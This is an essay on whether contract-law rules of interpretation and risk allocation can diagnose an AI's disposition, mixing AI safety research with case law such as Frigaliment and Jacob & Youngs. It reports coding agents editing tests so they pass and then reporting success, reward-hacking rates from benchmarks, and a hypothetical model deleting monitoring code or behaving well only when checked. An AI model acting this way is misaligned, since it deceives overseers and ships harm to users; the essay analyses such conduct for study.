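# Risk Allocation and the Diagnosis of Disposition: A Limit on Legal Analogies for Judging AI

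## Why would anyone judge an AI by the rules used to read contracts?

Contract law has many rules for agreements whose words are unclear or incomplete. Some concern *interpretation*, or working out what the words of an agreement or instruction mean. Others concern *gap-filling*, or supplying a term for a situation the agreement does not cover. People who instruct AI systems face the same problems, since a short request can have several meanings and leaves most situations unmentioned. When an AI carries out such a request in an unwelcome way, they can easily borrow a lawyer's test and ask whether an ordinary competent reader in the same position could have understood the request that way. Whether the result reveals anything about the AI itself and what it will do next is a separate question.

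Suppose a release manager tells a coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits and runs software on its own, to "get the tests passing before the release." Tests are small programs that run part of a product and compare the result with the right answer. One test is failing because the billing code produces an invoice of $100 when the correct amount is $110. The agent changes the 110 in the test to 100, runs all the tests again and reports that they pass. The bug ships, and the company undercharges its customers for a week before anyone notices.

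The agent did literally what the manager asked. The instruction did not forbid editing a test, and engineers do sometimes change a failing test because the test itself is wrong. But the manager wanted working billing code and was using the tests as a proxy for it. That proxy becomes less reliable as software grows. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, compares how often agents pass the tests they can see with how often they pass hidden ones. In the worst cases, the gap widens by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

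Real agents also tamper with tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. They altered the tests in two standard collections of programming tasks to contradict the written task descriptions, so that a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in a version built from realistic multi-file projects. Anthropic's Claude models mostly took shortcuts by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade.

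The wording of the request greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated on one set of short problems, with the rate falling from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. Every version of the prompt banned modifying tests, but the strictest also told the agent to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test. The release manager's critics could use this result to show how much a careless request contributes, while the agent's critics could use it to show that the model takes shortcuts unless somebody spells out the alternative.

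Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found a similar pattern with defective tests. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its program once, Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. On nine problems whose tests contradicted the problem statement, for instance by rejecting correct solutions, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine is a small sample, and on some of those problems cheating was close to the only way to pass.

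Newer models still do this. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The digest also lists "rationalizing around explicit constraints on narrow semantic grounds," which is roughly what people mean when they complain of lawyerly reading. The people who write the instructions can also be careless. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, reproduces a case in which the instructions used the words "DON'T have to modify" about the tests. Literally, this made changing the tests optional, but the agent took it as a reason to leave the existing tests alone and write its own in a separate file.

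At the company with the wrong invoices, the finance department wants to know whether the company, whose manager typed the vague seven-word request, or the firm that sold the agent should bear the cost. This is a question of *risk allocation*, deciding which party bears the loss when something goes wrong or a text is unclear. An engineer who must decide whether to give the agent access to the payroll code tomorrow wants to know what the agent's reading of the request shows about the agent. That is a question about *disposition*, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones not yet seen.

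Deciding who should bear a loss can give a different answer from deciding what the error shows about the agent's disposition. Perhaps the company should absorb the loss because its manager wrote a sloppy request, even though the agent correctly identified what the manager wanted. Or the seller may owe a refund for the agent's absurd reading of a request, even though the cause was a misleading file name that will never turn up again.

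The answer to the engineer's question also determines what the developer should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes code written to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to speed up a program, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs defences that take more resources. The deletion looks the same in both cases. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such incidents, concludes more generally that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment.

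### Misalignment and mistake

The vocabulary for this comes largely from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which groups the ways an AI can do serious harm by what would prevent them. *Misalignment* is when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A *mistake* is when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. More capable systems, better information and ordinary safety engineering reduce mistakes, while misalignment calls for defences that work against an adversary.

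In the ordinary sense of these words, the coding agent made a mistake if it thought the 110 in the test was a typo, and it was misaligned if it understood that the manager wanted correct invoices and changed the number anyway.

But Shah and colleagues use "know" much more broadly than usual. They count behaviour as misaligned when it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons are factors in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put such a factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An *extrinsic reason* is a factor in the surroundings that the model had no information about. For example, a joke about death that is funny in general may be awful because the user is at a funeral and nobody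 told the model.

Recklessness, which means going ahead while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, fits this pair of terms awkwardly. Suppose the agent thinks the manager would quite likely object to an edited test, but edits the test without asking. It did not know that it was acting against the manager's wishes, but it was aware that it might be. Shah and colleagues do not name this case, but their broad sense of "know" probably covers it, since the agent's own estimate of the risk is an intrinsic factor.

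Self-deception is a harder case. Shah and colleagues describe a trading system whose training rewards profit and penalises insider trading only when the system gets caught. Training may then select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. They class this as misalignment because the fault lies in the training and in what it built into the model. Many people would hesitate to say that the system knowingly did wrong.

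The broad sense also has a drawback. Gabor and colleagues saw Gemini delete test files in several runs after it had already solved the problem correctly, and they attributed this to training that taught it to clean up its own files. No designer would endorse that habit, and it is part of the model, so if it caused harm it would count as misalignment, even though nothing about it suggests defiance.

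Narrower definitions work better for judging how an AI read an instruction. *Misalignment* will mean acting against what the user or developer wants while knowing, or culpably disregarding, that one is doing so, which includes recklessness. *Mistake* will mean causing an unwanted result without realizing it, through confusion, ambiguity or lack of ability. Self-deception is a borderline case, and whether a particular instance counts as misalignment or mistake depends on how the false belief arose.

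### Rewards and prompts as incomplete contracts

The comparison with contracts is older than today's coding agents. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, started from reward functions, the formulas that score each of a learning system's actions in each situation. Designers want the formula to match what people value, but it often doesn't. In a boat-racing game, OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

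Economists study the same problem in hiring. The ideal would be a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but nobody can write one. An *incomplete contract* does not specify what should happen in some situation that arises, and in practice nearly every contract is incomplete. Even a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

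The reasons contracts are incomplete apply fairly well to AI rewards. Neither contract drafters nor reward designers can foresee everything, and working out and writing down more cases takes effort. Some contract terms are useless because they depend on facts that are not *verifiable*, which both parties may know but could not prove to a court at acceptable cost. Similarly, engineers may have a goal that they do not yet know how to turn into a working reward. Parties sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate or to let a court complete the terms once more is known, much as designers plan to revise a reward after watching the system run. The comparison is weakest for gaps that people leave to gain a bargaining advantage, since designers do not bargain with an AI system over its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and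 largely unavoidable.

Human contracts work anyway, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* explains how in its best-known passage. A contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, but doesn't mention the vase standing in her way. She walks around it because she takes the contract to include an implied term that if she breaks the vase, she will lose money, her job or her reputation, or at least feel some shame. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes knocks the vase over. Courts and shared norms fill the gaps in the worker's contract, and both sides can reason in advance about how they will do so.

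No fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" could replace this. If the boxes hold supplies for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter unless the patients believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can read a community's norms, predict what that community would condemn, and give weight to that prediction. The implied term in the release manager's request is easy enough to state: the AI should fix the code and, if a test is wrong, tell someone.

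Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, extended the comparison to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They suggest that a user who types a prompt implicitly proposes a contract, which they write as a pair (*a*, *r*). The model's action, *a*, is treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs, and *r* is a reward function that assigns a number *r*(*x*, *y*) to each combination of prompt *x* and output *y*. The user never observes *a*, only the output *y*.

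That last detail matters for judging an agent because the distribution *a* is close to what a disposition is, and *y* is a single draw from it. Two models with very different distributions can both produce the edited test, and *r* must give them the same score because it depends only on *x* and *y*.

The 2018 paper's use of "misaligned" doesn't reflect this difference either. The term covers any AI that acts on a reward function that departs from the true welfare of the people concerned, whether or not the AI knew better.

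### Guiding a reading and diagnosing a reader

An auditor judging an AI's compliance has good reasons to use the rules for reading contracts. With a vague instruction and a bad result, the auditor is in much the same position as a judge in a contract dispute, who has a text, a reader who acted on it, and a disagreement about what it meant. A *reasonable reading* is one that an ordinary competent reader in the same position could have reached. The auditor can apply that standard using the instruction, its context and the agent's conduct, without access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have. The standard also seems fair because it prevents users from blaming the machine for their own carelessness and developers from excusing a bad result with just any meaning the words could have.

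Asking what the AI intended looks unpromising by comparison. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey work that brings law into the design of AI systems. They warn that human-centred concepts such as intent and *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that most crimes require, may not suit AI.

Most published proposals, however, use law for a different purpose, which is to advise an AI before it acts. One of the three lines of research in the survey by Kolt and colleagues adapts methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason when their rules run out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise combines general principles with worked cases to specify how models should decide, and He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, use legal canons to make readings of an AI's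 written principles more consistent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly want a robot to work out that it should avoid the vase, but they offer no method for finding out why a robot broke one.

Diagnosis is a further step, in which we infer what led an agent to read a request as it did. A rule that provides excellent guidance can still be poor for diagnosis. Suppose a developer trains its agent to ask how a reasonable engineer would interpret each request. The agent will probably edit fewer tests. If it edits one anyway, the breach doesn't show whether the agent misjudged what a reasonable engineer would think or judged correctly and edited the test regardless.

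Following the rule is hardly more informative. An agent that had bad aims but understood the standard well could interpret instructions reasonably whenever someone was likely to check. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that a competent misaligned model will tend to act where it has plausible deniability, and a vague instruction provides plenty of it.

Courts apply the rules for unclear contracts partly for economic reasons, and the rules largely decide which party bears a loss. Calling an AI's reading of an instruction misaligned or mistaken is a claim about what caused that reading and what the system will do next. A verdict on whether the agent read its instruction reasonably may therefore settle who pays for the wrong invoices but leave the engineer unsure whether to trust the agent with payroll. Some contract scholars dispute that the rules are mainly about allocating risk,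 so that premise needs testing against the law before it can support any conclusion about AI.

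## What does a court decide when two parties read a contract differently?

Courts start from what the parties said and did, and mostly disregard what they privately thought. Lawyers call this the *objective theory* of contract. A person who makes a promise is bound by what a reasonable listener would have understood from the words and circumstances, even if the speaker meant something else or only wanted to end the conversation.

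*Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Company*, a 1907 Missouri case, concerned a conversation of that kind. The case appears in Open Casebook's *Formation*, a free online reading for law students. Embry's one-year contract had run out, and he told the company's president that he would leave at once unless he got another year. The president told him to go ahead, get his men out and not worry about it. The company dismissed Embry a couple of months later, and the president denied having meant to renew the contract. The appeals court held that whether the two men had made a contract depended on their words, not on any secret intention. The company was liable if a reasonable man would have understood the president to be promising another year's work and Embry did understand him that way.

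The practical reason for this approach is that if private meanings counted, anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming afterwards to have meant something else, and nobody could contradict the claim. Courts do still consider whether both sides understood a term in the same way and, if not, what each knew about the other's understanding.

### Whose meaning prevails

Under Section 201 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, if both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs. The Restatement is a summary of American law that courts often follow, although no legislature enacted it. One illustration in the official comments concerns a contract for horsemeat scraps with at least 50% protein. Both parties know that their trade treats 49.5% as 50%, so scraps with 49.5% protein satisfy the contract.

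If the parties attached different meanings to a word, a court in effect favours the one who had less warning of the misunderstanding when they made the agreement. If Ann and Ben sign a contract, Ann's meaning prevails if Ben knew what she meant and she did not know what he meant. It also prevails if Ben merely had reason to know her meaning and she had no reason to know his. The same tests apply in Ben's favour. In every other case, including when both had equal warning, neither has to accept the other's meaning, even if that means they never had a contract.

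Knowledge is a state of mind, so this is an exception to the idea that courts look only at outward conduct. The exception is narrow because the court asks what Ben knew about Ann's meaning, not what he wanted or why he kept quiet. If Ann had no warning of the misunderstanding, Ben loses whether he noticed it and said nothing or carelessly failed to notice it. His actual knowledge matters only when Ann was careless too.

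Open Casebook's *Interpretation* prints section 201 alongside *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), a North Carolina case that applied it. Adams, a developer, leased land from Joyner for an office park. He would owe extra rent for past years unless, by 30 September 1980, he had divided all the undeveloped land into lots eligible for their own leases. On that date, one lot had roads, water and sewer lines but no building. Joyner had understood the lease to require Adams to finish the buildings or at least be ready to start on them. Adams had understood it to require land that was ready to build on, which is what "developed" meant in the local property market.

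The trial judge found that the two had never agreed on this point, but awarded Joyner $93,695.75 because Adams had drafted the clause. The appeals court sent the case back for another finding. If Adams knew or had reason to know what Joyner meant, and she neither knew nor had reason to know what he meant, she would get the money. Otherwise her claim would fail.

The trial judge had used the rule that courts construe unclear text against the party that drafted it (*contra proferentem*). The appeals court pointed out that this rule rests on policy and is hardly a way of finding out what the parties meant. A drafter is likely to have looked after its own interests, is better placed to notice uncertainties and may even have left the wording unclear on purpose. Courts mostly apply the rule to take-it-or-leave-it contracts or where one side had much more bargaining power. Joyner and Adams were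 both experienced and had negotiated the clause at length, so the appeals court thought the rule did not apply to their dispute. Where the rule does apply, the drafter loses whether the unclear wording was careless or deliberate.

### What is chicken?

The best-known American case about a misunderstood word is *Frigaliment Importing Co., Ltd., v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp* (1960), in which Judge Friendly's opinion begins, "The issue is, what is chicken?" Frigaliment, a Swiss company, had ordered frozen chicken from B.N.S., a New York company, under two contracts made on the same day in May 1957. According to Studybuddy Pro's summary of the case, the first contract covered 75,000 pounds of birds weighing two and a half to three pounds each, at $33 per hundred pounds, and 25,000 pounds of smaller birds at $36.50. When the shipment arrived, the larger birds were old stewing chickens.

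Frigaliment argued that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying. B.N.S. argued that it meant any bird of the species that met the contract's terms on weight and quality. Dictionaries supported both meanings.

Much of the other evidence did too. The companies had negotiated mostly in German, according to an American Bar Association article on the case, but had used the English word "chicken." Frigaliment said it chose the English word because the German *Huhn* covers old birds as well as young ones. B.N.S. replied that Frigaliment's agent, when asked what kind of chicken he wanted, had said any kind and agreed that he meant *Huhn*. One of Frigaliment's witnesses testified that he would take "chicken" to mean a broiler, but in his own business he had been careful to write "broiler" whenever he wanted one. A witness for B.N.S. thought that chicken was everything except goose,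 duck and turkey.

The price also helped B.N.S. Young birds of the larger size were selling for more than the contract price of $33 per hundred pounds, so on Frigaliment's reading the seller had agreed to lose money. Because B.N.S. was new to the poultry business, Frigaliment could hold it to a special trade meaning only by showing that B.N.S. knew that meaning, or that the whole trade used the word that way so consistently that B.N.S. must have known it.

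Friendly concluded that B.N.S. honestly believed old birds would satisfy the contract. He added that this belief mattered only because it matched an objective meaning of "chicken." He saw no need to decide whether Frigaliment had expected young birds all along. As the party asking for damages, Frigaliment had to prove that the contract used the word in the narrower sense, and it had not done so.

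The burden of proof determines who loses when the judge cannot tell who is right. Nobody had shown that either company was dishonest, and both relied on a meaning that competent English speakers use, but Frigaliment still lost. In a dissent in another case the following year, Friendly wrote that it might have been better to hold that the two companies had never agreed. He thought Frigaliment would still have borne the loss, because B.N.S. had justifiably acted on its own understanding before anyone discovered the mistake.

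The route he had in mind goes back to *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), an English case about cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October, which the buyer meant, and one in December, which the seller meant. Nothing in the contract favoured either meaning. The court gave judgment for the buyer but gave no reasons, and later lawyers have taken the case to mean that there was no contract, since neither party had reason to prefer the other's meaning to its own. The seller kept the cotton and bore any loss on the deal. In *Frigaliment* the buyer bore the loss, but in both cases the loss fell on the party that was asking the court for money.

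Fault matters just as little once a court has settled what a contract requires. Liability for breach is *strict*, meaning that a party that breaks its promise owes compensation even if it was honest and careful. If Frigaliment had proved its narrower meaning, B.N.S. would have owed damages even though it sincerely thought it had delivered the right birds. Courts sometimes treat a deliberate breach more harshly, but the ordinary measure of damages does not depend on why the party failed to perform.

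Courts sometimes excuse parties from a contract, and these excuses also depend largely on who took which risk. In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before the concerts it had been hired for, and the court released both sides because their deal had implicitly depended on the hall's existence. When the parties were wrong about some fact, one of them may have to live with the error. Under section 154 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a party "bears the risk of a mistake" when the agreement gives it that risk, when it knew its information was limited but treated that information as good enough, or when a court finds it reasonable to assign it the risk.

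### Why courts place losses this way

Economists explain many of these rules as ways of reducing the total cost of making and enforcing agreements. Richard Posner, at the time a federal appeals judge, wrote that cost as a formula in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation* (2005):

C = x + p(x)[y + z + e(x, y, z)]

C is the total cost to society. The parties spend x on negotiating and drafting the contract. The probability that they end up in court, p(x), depends on x because clearer drafting makes disputes less likely. If they do, they spend y on the case and the court system spends z. The last term, e, is the cost of judicial error, which depends on how carefully the parties drafted the contract and how thoroughly everyone examined it later.

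The formula shows why a good legal system would leave some mistakes uncorrected. A longer trial with more witnesses raises y and z, and past some point the reduction in e is no longer worth the money. Signing an unclear contract isn't always careless either, since more drafting can cost more than the disputes it would prevent. The formula doesn't measure whether a party was honest. Dishonesty would affect the result only by changing one of the costs, for instance by making disputes more common.

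Much of the scholarly argument about interpretation is about how large these terms are. In *Risk-Averse Contract Interpretation*, Bagchi (2019) describes a long debate between formalists, who want courts to stay close to the written text, and contextualists, who are more willing to admit evidence about the negotiations, the parties' earlier dealings and the customs of the trade. Some formalists think this extra evidence makes judges more likely to go wrong. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, two of the most influential formalists, argue more modestly that most commercial firms are content if courts are right on average and would not pay for a deeper inquiry. Contextualists reply that words have no meaning outside a context, so a judge who refuses to hear about the parties' situation will unconsciously substitute her own.

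The formula also gives courts a reason to ask which party could have prevented a misunderstanding more cheaply. Suppose an importer orders "chicken," and one such order in twenty brings the wrong birds and wastes $10,000. The expected loss is $500 an order. The importer can reduce the chance of a mix-up to one in a hundred by adding the word "young" and having a clerk check the paperwork, which costs $20 an order. The exporter could achieve the same reduction only by asking every customer how it plans to use the birds, which would cost $450 an order.

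If the importer bears the loss from mix-ups, it will spend the $20, and the expected cost of each order will be $120, which is the $20 plus a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10,000. If the exporter bears the loss, it will not spend $450 to save $400, so the expected cost will stay at $500, which the exporter will add to its prices. Putting the loss on the importer therefore saves $380 an order.

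About one importer in a hundred will still lose $10,000 after taking every sensible precaution. The exporter who asked no questions was not careless either, because asking would have cost more than it saved. The rule places the loss on the importer to influence what other importers do. Two firms that thought about the matter in advance could agree to the same arrangement, but the rule matters because few firms negotiate over what "chicken" means.

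A court could use similar arithmetic to decide who pays for the wrong invoices in the release manager story. The strict prompt that nearly ended GPT-5's cheating in one experiment was only a few sentences longer than the loose one, which suggests that the customer can avoid the problem cheaply. But a seller with thousands of customers might remove the habit for all of them at once. The court wouldn't need to know whether the agent was confused or defiant to work out which party could avoid the problem at lower cost.

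### How courts' readings change what people write

People who draft contracts know roughly how courts will read them and write accordingly. *On the Writing and Interpretation of Contracts* (Shavell, 2003) models this. In the model, a method of interpretation is a function M that takes the written contract K and returns M(K), the contract a court will enforce. Each term costs the parties α to write, and they choose the contract that maximizes V(M(K)) − αn(K), where V is the expected value of the enforced contract and n(K) is the number of terms in the written one.

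In Shavell's example, a seller can make something from any of four materials, A, B, C and D. Under normal conditions, which have a probability of 0.8, D is best and gives the parties a joint payoff of 22. If an unusual problem arises, with a probability of 0.2, C is best and gives 12, while D gives 8 and A gives 6. Writing a term costs 2. The parties could write two terms, one for each situation, and get exactly what they want:

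0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 − 4 = 16.0

Or they could write "use D" with no qualification and save the cost of the second term:

0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 8 − 2 = 17.2

They could also specify D for normal conditions and say nothing about the problem. If courts fill that gap with A, the contract is worth 16.8. The parties therefore do best to write "use D." That wording is clear, but in the one case out of five when the problem arises, both parties would prefer C.

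A court that knew this could fill the gap with C. The parties could then write a single term for normal conditions and end up with 18, more than under any of the other arrangements. Shavell proves that in his model some method of interpretation is always better than enforcing contracts exactly as written, because filling even one gap sensibly lets some parties leave out a term. The result assumes that interpretation is free. He also argues that courts should sometimes override a clear but general term. A homeowner who orders an oak floor would probably accept maple if a shortage delayed the oak for six months, and leaves out the exception only because writing it down takes effort. For people who want oak regardless, Shavell suggests an "I really mean it" option that would bind the court to the exact words.

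When a court fills a gap in a contract, the term it chooses will suit some groups of people better than others. A *default rule* is a term that the law supplies unless the parties write a different one. Suppose that 60% of parties want A in some situation and would gain 10 from it, while 40% want B and would gain 30. The situation arises one time in ten, so the right term is worth an average of 1 to each party in the A group and 3 to each in the B group. If writing a term costs 5, nobody will write one. With A as the default, the B group loses 3 each, an average of 1.2 across all parties. With B as the default, the A group loses 1 each, an average of 0.6. The court should therefore choose B, even though most parties want A. If writing a term cost only 0.5, whichever group disliked the default would write its own term, and the court should choose A so that fewer parties have to write one.

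Parties who took their silence to mean A, as most people in their position would, did not misread anything, but under the first of those defaults a court still reads it as B.

Some defaults go further and supply a term the parties would not have chosen, in order to make one of them speak up. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named these *penalty defaults* in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Their main example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A broken crankshaft had stopped a mill in Gloucester, and a carrier delivered the shaft several days late to the engineers who were to make a new one. The miller sued for his lost profits. The court held that a carrier is liable only for losses that naturally follow from such a delay or that both parties could have had in mind when they made the contract. In the court's view, the carrier had no reason to think that a late delivery would keep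 the mill idle.

Ayres and Gertner pointed out that the miller knew how much depended on the shaft and the carrier did not. If carriers had to pay for every loss, a miller with a lot at stake would say nothing and pay the ordinary rate, and the carrier would not know which packages needed extra care. Refusing to compensate silent millers gives them a reason to speak. The carrier can then take more care, charge more or turn down the job. A plainer explanation of *Hadley* is that most shippers stand to lose ordinary amounts and would rather have the lower price. On either explanation, the ruling against the miller has little to do with any failing of his. He could reasonably have expected the carrier to pay, and a court that wanted the next miller to disclose what was at stake would still rule against him.

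The other main influence on these rules is the need for verifiable facts. A private understanding is hard to prove in court because, by the time anyone asks about it, money is at stake and the parties are strongly tempted to remember whatever version suits them. This is why Friendly devoted his opinion to dictionaries, regulations and market prices. Bagchi quotes Schwartz's argument that parties do not make their contracts depend on information they cannot verify, and that they would reject default rules that did.

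Shavell's model assumes the same limit. Each pair of parties has a type, which determines what they would gain from each action in each situation. The court knows how common the types are but cannot observe the type of the pair in front of it, so it has to treat all pairs who wrote the same words alike. Similarly, a reward function that depends only on a prompt and an output has to give the same reward to every model that produces the same output from the same prompt.

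### Does contract law only allocate risk?

Courts often consider what the parties meant. The Restatement defines interpretation as finding out the meaning of a promise or agreement, and a meaning the parties shared takes priority over any of the tests about who knew what. In such a case, the court is finding a fact about both parties, not choosing between them. In one example from the comments reprinted by Open Casebook, a contractor is to be paid by the square yard of "concrete surface included in the bridge deck." A bridge deck has sides and an underside, but both parties had based their estimates on the top alone, so the contractor is paid only for that.

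Courts also consider what the parties were trying to achieve. In another example, a divorced father agrees to pay $1,200 a year for his son until the boy enters college and $2,200 a year while he is there. At nineteen the son finishes school and is drafted into the army. Read literally, the agreement requires the father to keep paying $1,200 a year. But if a court finds that the agreement's main purpose was to support and educate the boy, the father owes nothing during his son's military service.

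Even when a contract leaves something out, a court often has more than policy to go on. English courts will imply a term if it is so obvious that, had a bystander suggested it during the negotiations, both parties would have testily replied, "Oh, of course!" In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a New York court considered a contract that gave Wood the exclusive right to market a fashion designer's products for a share of the profits, but did not say he had to market them. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Wood had implicitly promised reasonable efforts, because the rest of the deal made little sense otherwise. The release manager's request would easily pass the bystander test, because it was obvious that the agent should not leave the billing code alone and change the correct answer instead.

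Under the official comments, a court should supply a term that fits "community standards of fairness and policy" only where there was in fact no agreement. The comments state that it should do this rather than imagine what the parties would have negotiated. A court therefore looks first to shared meaning, then to what each party knew and, if neither settles the matter, to burdens of proof, defaults and policy.

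In practice, finding what a contract means can be hard to separate from choosing a fair result, because the same evidence often serves both. Bagchi argues that courts should usually read unclear terms in line with market norms. Those norms indicate both what the parties probably intended and what a reasonable contract in that market would contain, so a judge who relies on them may never have to say which she was looking for.

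How much of contract law is about risk therefore depends partly on how often courts fail to find a shared meaning. Scholars long assumed that the search fails quickly when a contract doesn't address the disputed point. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested that assumption by taking real contracts, hiding a term that the parties had negotiated, and describing a dispute that the term would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

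One of the contracts was between the rapper Polo G and an agency that had booked him for a European tour. In the invented dispute, he slips, injures himself and cancels the show, and the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the commission whatever the reason he cancelled, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. The other two contracts were an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm and a supply agreement between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company.

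The 465 lay readers recovered the hidden term 55% of the time, the 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and a group of six language models 88%. The difference between lawyers and lay readers was not statistically significant. On the rapper's contract, the lay readers scored 32% and the leading models scored over 90%. In a second test on 119 contracts, most of them from 2026, the models averaged 87%.

Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps are rarer than scholars have supposed, and that courts could often recover what the parties would have written instead of falling back on policy. Their results support this for the kind of term they hid. They exclude silences that cover an unresolved disagreement, where there is nothing to recover. Every hidden term had once been in the contract, so the surrounding text may have contained more clues to it than to a term nobody ever wrote.

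When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract and gave the models only its title and the dispute, accuracy fell to 68%, still far above chance. They estimate that general expectations about deals of that type accounted for about two-thirds of the models' success, and the language of the particular contract for the rest. In the larger set, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market default and 60% of the time when it didn't. So a good part of the 88% reflects knowledge of what such parties normally agree to, which a sensible default rule would also supply. A court that relied on the models would still err fairly often when the parties had wanted something unusual.

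The lawyers ran into the same difficulty with the bottles. The tea company had told the manufacturer to expect an order for about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. Most of the lawyers who got this wrong answered that the company owed nothing without a signed purchase order. Arbel and Hoffman call that a sensible guess and think the industry probably works that way normally. But these two firms had agreed on something else, and the hidden clause made the tea company liable for stock produced based on its forecasts.

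Contract interpretation is therefore partly an inquiry into what people had in mind, so the claim that it only allocates risk is too strong. But courts look for the meaning the parties gave their words, or the purpose they shared, when they made the deal, and neither of these is a motive. The tea company in the invented dispute might have honestly believed that a forecast committed it to nothing, or it might have known that it owed the money and hoped the manufacturer would not sue. In both cases, the hidden clause would mean the same thing and the company would owe the same amount.

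In the High Court of Australia's *Barrier Wharfs Ltd. v. W. Scott Fell & Co. Ltd* (1908), the owners of a wharf claimed that a firm had contracted to unload its steamers there and had then taken them to other wharves. According to one judgment, the claim would fail if the two sides had not finished making their agreement, even if the firm had meanly backed out of nearly completed negotiations for "some unworthy reason."

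## Does contract law ever ask what kind of party it is dealing with?

In June 1914 the building firm Jacob & Youngs stopped work on a country house for George Kent. The house had cost more than $77,000, and Kent still owed $3,483.46. According to Whitney's course notes on the case, the contract called for galvanized wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture," meaning pipe from one particular maker. Kent moved in, and in March 1915 he learned that some of his pipe came from other factories. His architect told the firm to redo the plumbing. By then most of it was inside the walls, so replacing it would have meant demolishing much of the finished house. The firm left the pipes in place and sued for the balance.

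The case reached New York's highest court, where Cardozo, the judge who had found an implied promise of reasonable efforts in Lady Duff-Gordon's contract, wrote the majority opinion. The firm had used the wrong pipe by oversight and maintained that the substitute was just as good. Cardozo held that Kent had to pay the balance, minus any loss in the house's value from the substitution, which was little or nothing. But he reserved this leniency for honest builders whose fault was trivial and unintentional, writing that "the willful transgressor must accept the penalty of his transgression."

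The contract also required the firm to replace defective work. When the New York Court of Appeals refused to rehear *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), it limited Kent to damages on that promise too, because the defect was "trivial and innocent."

This counts against the view that contract law only decides which party bears a loss. If two builders put the same pipe in the same house and did almost no harm, the one who did it on purpose could lose $3,483.46, while the careless one would collect nearly all of it. A court has to find out something about the builder to tell the two cases apart.

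A court doesn't need to know a builder's state of mind to decide what the contract required, though. Both builders promised Reading pipe and both broke the promise. Their state of mind matters only when the court decides what should follow from the breach. The two steps overlap a little, because Cardozo also asked whether exact compliance was a condition of Kent's duty to pay, which lawyers usually treat as a question about what the contract means. But a builder's motive for swapping pipes halfway through a job is poor evidence of what the two sides meant when they signed.

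### What a deliberate breach reveals

Cardozo's remark was an aside, since his builder was innocent, and the American Law Institute's Restatement follows the ordinary rule that the reason for a breach does not affect damages. French and German law are closer to Cardozo's view. They make a deliberate contract-breaker pay even for unforeseeable losses, which an innocent one would not owe.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2009), in *An Information Theory of Willful Breach*, argue that a deliberate breach can justify higher damages than an inadvertent one that causes the same loss, because it is evidence of other harm. Some people in business are what they call "nasty" types, who cheat whenever they think they can get away with it, and most of their cheating is never discovered. These people are more likely than others to break a contract on purpose, so a deliberate breach raises the probability that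 the party responsible has also cheated in other ways. Damages above the visible loss are a response to that inferred pattern and to the choice to do business that way.

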